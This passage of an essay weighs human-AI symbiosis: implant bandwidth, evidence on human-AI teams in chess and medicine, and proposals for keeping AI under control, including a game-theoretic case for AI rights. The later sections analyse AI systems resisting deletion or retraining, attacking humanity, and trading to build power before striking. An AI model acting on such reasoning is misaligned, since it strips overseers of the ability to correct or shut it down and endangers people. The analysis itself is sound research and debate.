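The speech figure assumes five characters a word and one bit a character, and the tests behind these numbers differ, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, an implant that bypasses the muscles ends up close to the speed of a hand on a mouse, which is suggestive but not proof, because better electrodes and software might raise the record. Neuralink has already improved the software by training a model on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться»,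 скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that this cut recalibration time for some participants from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week. The rival company Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second in tests of its implant, but this measures what the device can carry, which may be far more than a person has to say.

Neuroscientists have also criticized the 10-bit estimate itself. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that it leaves out much of the fast, largely unconscious control of the body, such as the constant adjustments a tennis player's brain makes to dozens of muscles. That is a fair correction to the original paper's title, but Musk's argument is about conveying thoughts and wishes to an AI, which doesn't require sending it information about muscles.

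Even a perfect link would speed up only communication. Suppose a doctor working with an AI on a difficult case spends eight minutes thinking and two reading or speaking. An implant that made communication instantaneous would cut the total from ten minutes to eight, making them 1.25 times as fast, though the AI might have been ready after a second.

Musk's own numbers lead to the same difficulty. At 100 bits a second, a person would need about 317 years to send what computers exchange in one second. At a million bits a second, the rate he thought Neuralink might reach in five years, it would still take nearly twelve days.

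The strongest reply is that implants could read more than people are able to say. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines wearing a band that reads her brain from outside while she reviews an AI agent's work. A graph's labels confuse her and a paragraph annoys her. A model turns these vague reactions into clear instructions for the agent, which fixes both problems. Because she doesn't have to produce sentences, the AI becomes an extension of her rather than a coworker she struggles to keep up with. If the brain holds a great deal that people never manage to express, a machine that reads it at an earlier stage might get around the 10-bit limit.

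This could make AI far more pleasant to use. But putting a wish into words is partly how people find out whether they really have it. Musk similarly told Fridman that having to compress ideas may force people to work out what is essential in them. A flash of annoyance at a colleague's email isn't a decision to reply rudely. The vaguer the signal, the more the model has to fill in from its general knowledge of what people tend to want, until most of the instruction comes from the model.

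People probably don't need a fast link to keep a say in decisions either, since a veto takes only one bit. Heads of government can run countries of many millions with a few decisions a day because other people carry them out, not because they talk quickly. To govern an AI, people would have to understand the choices well enough to make them, and the AI would have to obey. An implant might help somewhat with understanding. Musk is right that a faster link could give an AI more information about what people want, but it would give the AI no reason to obey them.

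### Which part would be in charge

Musk told Fridman that an AI might serve the slower partner because humans could be useful to it as a "source of will". In his account, the limbic system, an old part of the brain involved in emotion and drives, produces desires for food and sex. The cortex is much more intelligent, yet it spends most of its effort satisfying those desires. Phones and computers are already a third layer that serves the other two. A superintelligence could be a larger third layer, with human desires still giving it something to do.

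The brain shows that a simpler part can direct a cleverer one, but the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body. An animal whose cortex ignored hunger would have starved, so evolution favoured animals in which the two worked together. An AI in a data centre has no such history with the person it is connected to, and if it served millions of users, one user's death would barely affect it.

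Musk's main example also shows what can go wrong. He notes that most human sex has no purpose except pleasure. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but the cortex invented contraception, which lets people satisfy the desire without having them. An AI designed to make the limbic system happy could do something similar to people. It might learn to produce the feeling of a good life without providing one, especially through an implant that could stimulate the brain as well as read it. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, is meant to work by stimulation, and *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*, from Tom's Hardware, reports his claim that it is ready. Sending images to a blind person is a long way from manipulating what someone wants, but it means that signals would travel into the brain as well as out of it.

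Altman's essay offers an even less comforting example, in which the human part of the partnership governs little. He thinks the merge has already begun, and his evidence is that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and he himself has "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do".

Competition would push in the same direction. A merged person who stopped to consider each of the AI's proposals would be slower than one who accepted them all, and slower still than an AI with nobody attached. A human partner can avoid making Cotra's chess programs play worse only by agreeing with every move. People could decide to accept the delay of thinking things over, and in law or medicine they may well want to. But those who contributed least would be best able to keep up with AI, which was the purpose of merging.

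### Would the survivors be human?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks Altman's proposal amounts to replacing humanity. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres quotes Altman's remark that a merge could mean plugging electrodes into our brains or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. Torres doesn't count friendship with a chatbot as a merge, since people who have intimate relationships with AI remain separate from it. Torres reads Altman as wanting something far more radical. A superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital for the two to be one species.

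That conclusion is premature, because electrodes are a third possibility, and Arbaugh is still a member of *Homo sapiens* with them. But Altman also writes that we will be the first species to design its own descendants, and a thousand electrodes hardly count as a descendant. If the merge has to make people equal to a superintelligence, almost all of the thinking would have to happen in the machine, which raises the question of what the body would be for.

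Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* disappears, from "final extinction", in which it disappears without leaving any successors. A fully digital humanity would avoid final extinction but not terminal extinction. Someone who cares mainly that minds like ours continue could call this survival. But the symbiosis claim is that biological humans would survive, and by that standard symbiosis would have failed.

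Supporters' best reply is that the change could be gradual and harm nobody. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that did the same job. She would wake up after each operation with the same memories, friends and opinions. She would not have died at any point, so it seems odd to say that she was gone at the end. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued along these lines that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's psychology, whatever physical form supports it. If everyone went through this willingly, a supporter could say that the species had ended without harm to anyone, roughly as childhood ends when people grow up.

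For an individual, this is a strong argument, although nobody knows whether electronic neurons would preserve consciousness. It is much weaker if the process copies the brain instead of gradually replacing it. A scan that left the original person alive would produce two people, and the original's later death would still be the death of a person. Even with gradual replacement, people could survive while their species didn't, because no biological humans would remain if everyone made the change.

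Implants alone wouldn't lead to this, because they aren't inherited. Every child of two people with implants would be born without one and would need an operation to join the merge. Some would refuse it, and others couldn't afford it or would live where no surgeon offered it. Those people would be the biological humans whose survival was in question, and they would have to live alongside superintelligent machines and people who had merged with those machines.

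## What work would be left for people

People who never merged with machines would have to deal with them as separate parties, much as a patient deals with a surgeon.

Some human roles are productive, meaning that a person improves the result by finding a bug, spotting a tumour or thinking of a better plan. Others are roles of authority, in which a person has the right to decide. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, and may even be better at predicting whether she will be glad she had it, but still needs her consent. Choosing goals and bearing responsibility for the outcome are also roles of authority.

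A machine can replace people in a productive role by getting better at the job, but a patient's right to refuse surgery survives better machine surgeons because it never depended on her surgical skill. However, an AI partner that optimizes only for results has no reason to keep asking for her consent, since waiting for an answer slows it down. People could therefore keep their authority after their work stopped being useful, but only if the machines respected that authority or human institutions could still protect it.

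A productive role has to pass a test. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, writes it as

Δ = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)},

where *P* is performance, *H* is the human and *A* is the AI. The pair has to beat whichever partner does better alone, so Δ must be above zero. Suppose a person scores 60 on some task, an AI scores 90 and the two together score 80. The AI has improved the person's work by 20 points, and a company selling the AI could truthfully advertise that. But the person has made the AI's work 10 points worse.

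### What happened in chess

Chess players have been testing human-computer teams for almost thirty years. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, introduced "advanced chess" a year later, in which players could consult a computer during the game. "Freestyle" tournaments then let teams combine people and programs as they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported a surprise win in one of them by two amateurs with three computers, who beat teams of strong grandmasters. Kasparov, writing in *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books, credited their skill at "coaching" their machines to look deeply into positions. He also recalled that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

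*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes the freestyle chess teams of 2005 to 2008, known as centaurs, as better than both the best humans and the best machines. Their advantage may have been smaller than their reputation suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves from eight freestyle tournaments and from games computers played alone in the same years. The freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

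The advantage people gave chess programs, whatever its size, shrank as the programs improved. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites tournament evidence that once strong programs were involved, skill at chess predicted the winner less well, and skill at choosing and tuning programs began to matter. For a while, people could still help by deciding which program to trust when two disagreed, but a program now makes that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

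*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that people may remain valuable in setting objectives, selecting tools, handling exceptions and governing the whole system, even when they can no longer improve the chess moves. But selecting tools is a productive job like any other, and a machine already does it in chess, which casts doubt on the popular idea that people will always be able to move up to higher-level work. Setting objectives is different, because a better chess program can't show that somebody was wrong to want to play chess.

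Correspondence chess is the nearest thing to a modern centaur tournament, since players can think about a move for days and use any program. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of the opponents he beat seems to have entered the wrong move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding similar errors and forfeits, the 120 games Edwards didn't play in produced one win. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that every game in the next final was drawn except ten, which were decided by the sudden death of one of the players, and that ten people shared the title.

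Edwards thinks the human contribution has nearly disappeared. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he shows games from a few years earlier that he won by finding a move too deep for the programs to find, sometimes before the game had begun. He thinks the main hope left may be very long manoeuvres in blocked positions. He tried one in the final and took 37 moves to lure a pawn forward, but the game was still a draw.

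The many draws in correspondence chess don't prove that the humans were useless, because both sides had human help. Chess may be a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake. A proper test would require the organizers to enter a few programs without human help and see whether they did worse. One former high-ranking player argues in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a forum discussion, that they would, since people can still find errors in opening books and steer opponents into them. Even if that is right, a person has to spend a great deal of time to add very little.

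### Pairs against the better partner

Chess is an unusually tidy game, so its history might not carry over to other work. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for a pattern across many kinds of task. They screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the 370 resulting comparisons on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

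On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (*g* = −0.23). Results varied enormously, and the most informative difference was whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs outperformed both partners when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

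One set of experiments in the review shows this by changing only the task, while keeping the design and the AI's accuracy of 73 percent the same. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to always accept its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

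Pairs also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between set options (*g* = −0.27). They may have done better on tasks such as writing or making images (*g* = 0.19), but there were too few of those comparisons to rule out chance. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job from the start, which is how most human teams work.

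Most of the AI in those experiments is now very old. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents find new papers, extract the results and update the averages. The system's October 2026 run covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, human-AI pairs do better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). The second gap looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, so there may have been no change.

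The new evidence on this question is more limited than its 420 papers suggest. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, or about 9 percent, include a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help AI. The system includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than current ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of the data their agents extracted.

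One hopeful finding is that pairs did better when people and AI divided the work between them. The division may not have caused the improvement, since researchers might divide the work mainly where it divides naturally. A causal link would make sense, though, because a person who does only the parts she is best at has fewer chances to make mistakes in the rest.

### When correcting a machine makes it worse

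*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that human-AI pairs lose to strong machines because, as a machine improves, the person has fewer of its mistakes to correct but just as many chances to overrule it wrongly.

For example, suppose a person catches half of a machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules 1 percent of its correct answers. That is a very good reviewer. Over 1,000 decisions, she would have the following effect:

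| Machine's correct answers alone | Mistakes she fixes | Correct answers she spoils | Correct answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 8 | 892 |
| 900 | 50 | 9 | 941 |
| 980 | 10 | 9.8 | 980.2 |
| 990 | 5 | 9.9 | 985.1 |
| 999 | 0.5 | 10 | 989.5 |

The person who signs off on the machine's results stops being useful once it is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time, even though her skill never changes. She might not notice, because the results keep getting better.

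She could respond by overruling the machine only when she is very sure. That helps if she knows which cases those are. *Modeling the Centaur* tested something similar by pairing Leela, a very strong chess program, with Maia, which imitates human players. It found that an expert trying to tell when each partner had the advantage could identify only a small part of that advantage.

It could still be worth keeping the reviewer when she lowers the average, because averages treat every mistake as equally bad. With the machine that is right 990 times in 1,000, she causes the pair to get about five more answers wrong. Suppose each ordinary mistake does 1 point of harm, and every 1,000 decisions carry a 1 in 10,000 chance that the machine attempts something that would do 100,000 points of harm. If she would stop half of those attempts, she prevents 5 points of harm on average, which roughly offsets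 the extra mistakes. If the disaster were likelier or worse, she would prevent more harm than she adds.

Vaccaro and colleagues write that helping people perform better can be the right aim where full automation is unsafe or where an AI's values don't match ours. But the machines discussed in the symbiosis debate are far more capable than their human reviewers, who can stop a disaster only if they recognize it as one.

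### One engineer and a million lines of code

Software development shows how human and AI roles might separate. Suppose a company wants to translate a million-line program into a newer programming language. One engineer gives the job to a team of AI agents, and they finish within a month.

A programmer supervising AI agents as they rewrite a million-line program checks their work by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and looking for differences. Reading the code at 200 lines an hour would take her 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. She also breaks the job into parts, notices when an agent is repeating itself without making progress, and works out which of the old program's quirks the customers rely on.

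All of this is productive work, even though it looks like management. The agents could take over each part once they did it better than she does, just as a program took over the choice between chess programs. She would still decide whether the company should rewrite the program, how much risk to take with its customers' data, and when to switch over. Better agents could advise her on those questions, but accepting the risk would still be up to the company.

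Translating a program is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can check the new version's output against the old one's, although only for the inputs somebody thought to try. A new product has no old version to compare against, so somebody has to say what it should do, and they would probably learn a lot about that by trying to build it.

She can fairly answer for her choice of tests, but it is harder to see how she can answer for a flaw in line 640,000, which she has never read and no test has covered. If the company keeps her mainly so that there is someone to blame, she still has a job, but one with little authority.

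### How an optional aid becomes a necessity

So far, the doubt has been about what people contribute. People may also be coming to depend on AI, which can happen without anyone choosing it.

A driver who uses satellite navigation every day, for example, gradually forgets her routes, but she could relearn them in a few weeks. Her children may never learn to read a map. Shops then stop selling maps because few people buy them, and delivery companies set schedules that nobody could keep without satellite navigation. By then the driver's own memory hardly matters, because the businesses around her operate as if everyone has the device.

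In biologists' terms, a facultative (optional) partnership has become an obligate (necessary) one, or at least moved a long way towards it. The skills that individuals have forgotten are the easiest part to recover. It is much harder to bring back teachers, equipment and spare time in the timetable after a generation without them. Growth can also make people dependent on AI. If AI lets a hospital treat twice as many patients with the same staff, the hospital would have to turn half of them away to work without it, even if every doctor were as skilled as before.

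### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Researchers have measured the loss of individual skill most directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after doctors got used to having it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent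 of 648 patients examined without it.

That is a big drop for such a short time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the drop was due more to reduced attention than to lost knowledge.

The drop could have other explanations, because this was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomized trial. Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers couldn't check because they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

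The drop was also uneven. Detection fell by 15 points among the five women doctors and by about 3 among the 14 men, and the men's drop, taken alone, could have been chance. The women had started with a much higher rate, and the centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest. Very high rates often fall back towards the average on their own. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

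A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
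|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The researchers could still have missed a modest decline, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

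Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with the software and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, although the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

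AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, though the study had only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in just one study, the Polish one.

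So a few months with an AI assistant probably won't ruin an experienced doctor's skills. But these doctors still held the camera, looked at every image and decided what to remove, while the software only pointed out places to look. Someone who spent twenty years approving an AI's diagnoses would get far less practice, and nobody has yet been able to test how that would affect their skills.

### Skills worth keeping, and their price

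People would need different skills for checking AI and for doing without it. Checking takes a fairly small number of people who understand a subject deeply. They must be able to say what a good result would look like before they see the AI's answer, test that answer by a method the AI doesn't control, and recognize when a situation differs from those in which the AI has proved reliable. They don't always have to be able to do the work themselves, because some results are far easier to check than to produce.

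People can supervise a stronger AI partner only because checking work can be easier than doing it, and how much easier varies by task. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but nobody can check a thirty-year economic plan that way, and its full results would take thirty years to appear.

Withdrawal calls for many more people, though most of them would only need to be competent. They would have to grow and distribute food, keep water and electricity running, treat common illnesses and repair the machines used for this work. They would also need equipment that works without AI, because a farmer who remembers how to plough still can't use a tractor that needs authorisation from a data centre to start.

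People can withdraw from one AI system without giving up AI altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki name the option of replacing a system as one safeguard against permanent disempowerment, and replacing one AI with another takes much less skill than doing without AI. But replacement doesn't help if all the available systems share the same fault or act together.

The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of how practicing without the software would affect patients. If a hospital made its less experienced doctors work without it for one examination in five, they would miss growths in about 15 more patients out of every 1,000, taking the difference between 31.9 and 39.5 percent at face value. The same practice wouldn't add missed growths for experienced doctors, whom the software didn't measurably help. But as the AI improves, doctors practicing without it will miss more growths that it would have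 helped them find, and it will be harder to ask patients to accept that.

Doctors could practise without missing more growths by training on recordings, or by committing to their own answer before seeing the AI's, which takes extra time. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think for themselves before they accept a suggestion, as one remedy worth studying. Pilots already train in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face.

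If a country kept 50,000 people able to run its essential services without AI, and each spent a tenth of their working time practising these standby skills, the labour would equal 5,000 full-time jobs. Most governments could afford that. They would find it harder to pay for the spare equipment, or to give up the extra output that comes from designing a power grid or a hospital around AI.

A business that paid to maintain human skills would lose customers to competitors that didn't, and a doctor who insisted on practising those skills in a clinic that charged by the hour would lose patients too. Letting the skills go saves money every year and does harm only if the partnership between people and AI breaks down. Training has to begin long before that happens, because it takes a decade or more to produce an experienced surgeon, and other experienced surgeons have to do the teaching.

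## Who would hold control

Practising how to live without AI is worthwhile only if somebody has the authority to stop using it. Several writers have proposed ways to divide that authority between people and far more capable machines. Any such arrangement has to settle who can stop whom and keep the stronger side from abandoning it, especially once AI no longer needs people.

### Humans in command

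The simplest arrangement leaves people in charge. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it wants to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes the code as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

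Under the code, people can stop the AI, but not the reverse. This depends partly on how well the training works and partly on whether Microsoft will accept the disadvantages. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems that work on particular problems, within limits and with little autonomy, but a competitor could sell less restricted ones. Suleyman has accepted that keeping humans in control may mean less than maximum capability, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promises to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". He also calls this "kind of a novel position in the industry", which suggests that Microsoft might have to stop alone.

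Human control doesn't depend on AI needing people. A model that had learned to accept shutdown would accept it even if it could run its own power stations. But if that training failed in a self-sufficient AI, people would have nothing to bargain with. Microsoft in effect denies premise 2, that people will lose control, so its code offers no guidance on how to live with machines if that happens. The code is also weaker than most constitutions in one respect, because Microsoft wrote it and can rewrite it.

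### Handing over in stages

Yamakawa expects human control of AI to fail eventually, so he wants people to give it up in an orderly way. At the Tokyo meeting in July 2025, he described a transition from human-led to collaborative and then AI-led governance. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* lists the institutions he thinks this would need. Decentralized human groups that AIs trust would help lead the transition. An international "Mutual Benefit Treaty" would commit humans and AIs to defend each other, and in an "AI immune system", AIs would detect and restrain rogue AIs.

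Yamakawa's outline begins with a stage in which people can stop AI and ends with one in which AI can stop people. The middle stage is harder to describe because somebody has to decide when it is over, and the outline doesn't specify who. If people decide, they may never agree to give up their veto. If AI can end the stage by itself, people have already lost the veto.

The British monarchy went through something like these stages over several centuries. Its members are still alive and rich, but they couldn't take back the power to govern. A staged handover to AI that went equally well would keep humans alive without leaving them in control. The monarchy survived because Parliament found it useful or at least harmless, while revolutionaries in other countries didn't see their own monarchies that way.

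After the last stage, people's main protection would be AIs restraining other AIs. Much would depend on whether those AIs counted humans as part of the society they were defending. They would have an obvious interest in stopping a rogue system that attacked AIs, but less interest in stopping one that only took farmland from people. Speakers at the Tokyo meeting favoured a society of many AIs with different values, like the "eight million gods" of Shinto, over one dominant superintelligence. That would make it harder for any single system to rule, but AIs with different values might still agree that people used too much land.

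### Shared rules

Chakraborty would spread authority among institutions instead of transferring it between humans and AI. AI systems could learn and make decisions within approved areas, such as running a warehouse or scheduling a power grid. People would keep authority over goals, high-impact exceptions and when to interrupt the systems. Developers, the organizations that use AI, regulators, courts and the public would each oversee part of the system. When consequences were uncertain, an AI would have to prefer actions that people could undo. Anyone affected by an important decision could challenge it.

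Chakraborty simulated this kind of coexistence from 1,225 starting points, which combined different levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI, and 7 percent to a state in which neither side gained much. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and a high level usually led to domination. These shares depend on the chosen range of starting points and aren't probabilities, but the results suggest that rules work better when set early.

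More governance wasn't always better. On an index where 1 is the best possible coexistence, the case without governance scored 0.32, the well-governed case 0.99 and the over-governed case 0.35. The over-governed case also recovered very slowly after disruptions to the governing institutions.

In these equations, governance works automatically, like friction on a sliding box. Real rules need inspectors and judges to enforce them, and an AI needs a reason to obey. Chakraborty's reason is that AI depends on people for data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission and social legitimacy. But a self-sufficient AI could provide its own energy and maintenance, and legal permission would matter to it only if somebody could punish it for acting without permission.

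### Why both sides might attack

The most detailed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a Virginia Law Review article by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein. They ask what laws would make peace the better choice for both humans and AI, even if each cared only about its own aims. They don't assume that AI will share human goals or obey people.

An AI is property under present law, so its owner may delete or retrain it. The owner has a strong incentive to do so if the AI's goals are slightly wrong. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent. An AI that can plan would foresee this and have reason to resist. Because governments would back the owner, the AI would also have reason to disable anyone who might intervene, which could mean all of humanity.

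Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, "humans" and "AI". Each can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. Neither side gains from a half-hearted attack, which would leave its opponent able to retaliate. The game has these payoffs:

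| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans keep the peace, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and humans are in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both kept the peace.

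Only the order of the numbers matters. If peace were worth more to each side than a successful surprise attack, neither would want to strike first unless it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations between humans and AI might resemble that milder game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict and the hardest to escape.

Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI doesn't help in this game, because the AI already expects people to delete it and has nothing more to lose. Giving it a right not to be deleted might seem better. Suppose companies have to respect this right but may still make the AI work almost entirely for them, and an obedient AI then gets a payoff of 1,500 while humans get 3,500. The AI is better off obeying than fighting for 1,000.

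That peace is odd because it lasts only while people exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking. The peace is also fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of the 3,999 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would keep less than 2,999, so they would prefer to leave the AI alone for 3,000, and it would then attack. The right is also hard to trust, since every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves people with less, and they could later reverse it.

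### The right to make a deal and sue

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights. Hanson's proposal relies on law to protect what humans own. Salib and Goldstein would extend that protection to AIs' property, so that AIs have something to lose by breaking the law.

An ordinary sale shows how contracts change incentives. A seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers to pay 3. An honest trade leaves each of them with 3. Without courts, either can do better by cheating, so they don't trade and each is left with 1. If the victim can sue, a cheater ends up with only 2, so both prefer to be honest.

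A contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it if either side broke it. But courts could enforce small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes, then make another deal the next day. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. Because an attack would end the trade, both sides would have a reason to keep the peace.

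The other two rights support the contracts. If an AI couldn't own property, its developer could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue for damage, people could force it into deals by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these could suddenly shift the balance of power or hide such a shift. They take no firm position on voting, but note that foreign companies can enforce contracts without a vote.

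Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This evidence may not apply to humans and AIs, because the people involved were roughly equal in ability and neither side could copy itself or learn the other's job within hours.

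Even with profitable trade, each side needs some trust in the other. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. If long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while humans could still take everything from AI by force. Giving up something valuable at that point would be better evidence of good faith than a promise made under threat.

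### Where trade stops protecting people

The total of 1,667 trades depends on the model's assumption that an attack is worth 5,000 in total whenever it comes, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned until then. But a real AI that attacked after years of trading could keep its earnings and take the rest as well. Only the value of future trades would then give it a reason not to attack, and once it expected fewer than 1,667 more, attacking would be worth more than trading.

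Impatience makes this worse. Salib and Goldstein leave it out of their model and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But that holds only if the impatience is slight. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the decline has to be less than 0.06 percent per trade. A small risk that trade will end has the same effect, and so does a steady fall in the value of human work. Larger or growing gains from trade would help.

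Salib and Goldstein also recognize that cooperation in their model depends on trade having no known end. If both sides know which trade will be the last, each has reason to attack before it, and then to attack even earlier because it expects the other to do the same. A forecast that AI would need nothing from people by 2050 could therefore cause conflict long before then.

War destroys resources, which gives people some protection even without trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would be better off splitting everything equally. But if the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent, it could expect about 93 percent from fighting. Peace would still be possible, but the AI would accept no deal that left people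 with more than about 7 percent.

Salib and Goldstein concede that granting or withholding rights makes no difference if the first AI that people consider for rights can easily defeat them and needs nothing from them: "We are dead either way." Their proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which could threaten people but not defeat them easily. They expect this range to be wide, and to include some systems more capable than any human, because people may be worth hiring for a long time. Like Smith's argument about comparative advantage, this expectation depends on AI being short of something people don't also need.

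Rights could also make an eventual conflict worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully, buy more computing power with its earnings and attack once it could no longer lose. Without rights, it would have attacked earlier, when people still had some chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein still think rights would reduce the danger overall, because under their assumptions the alternative is almost immediate war. Readers who doubt that war is the default have less reason to accept the risk of granting rights.

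### Keeping humans necessary on purpose

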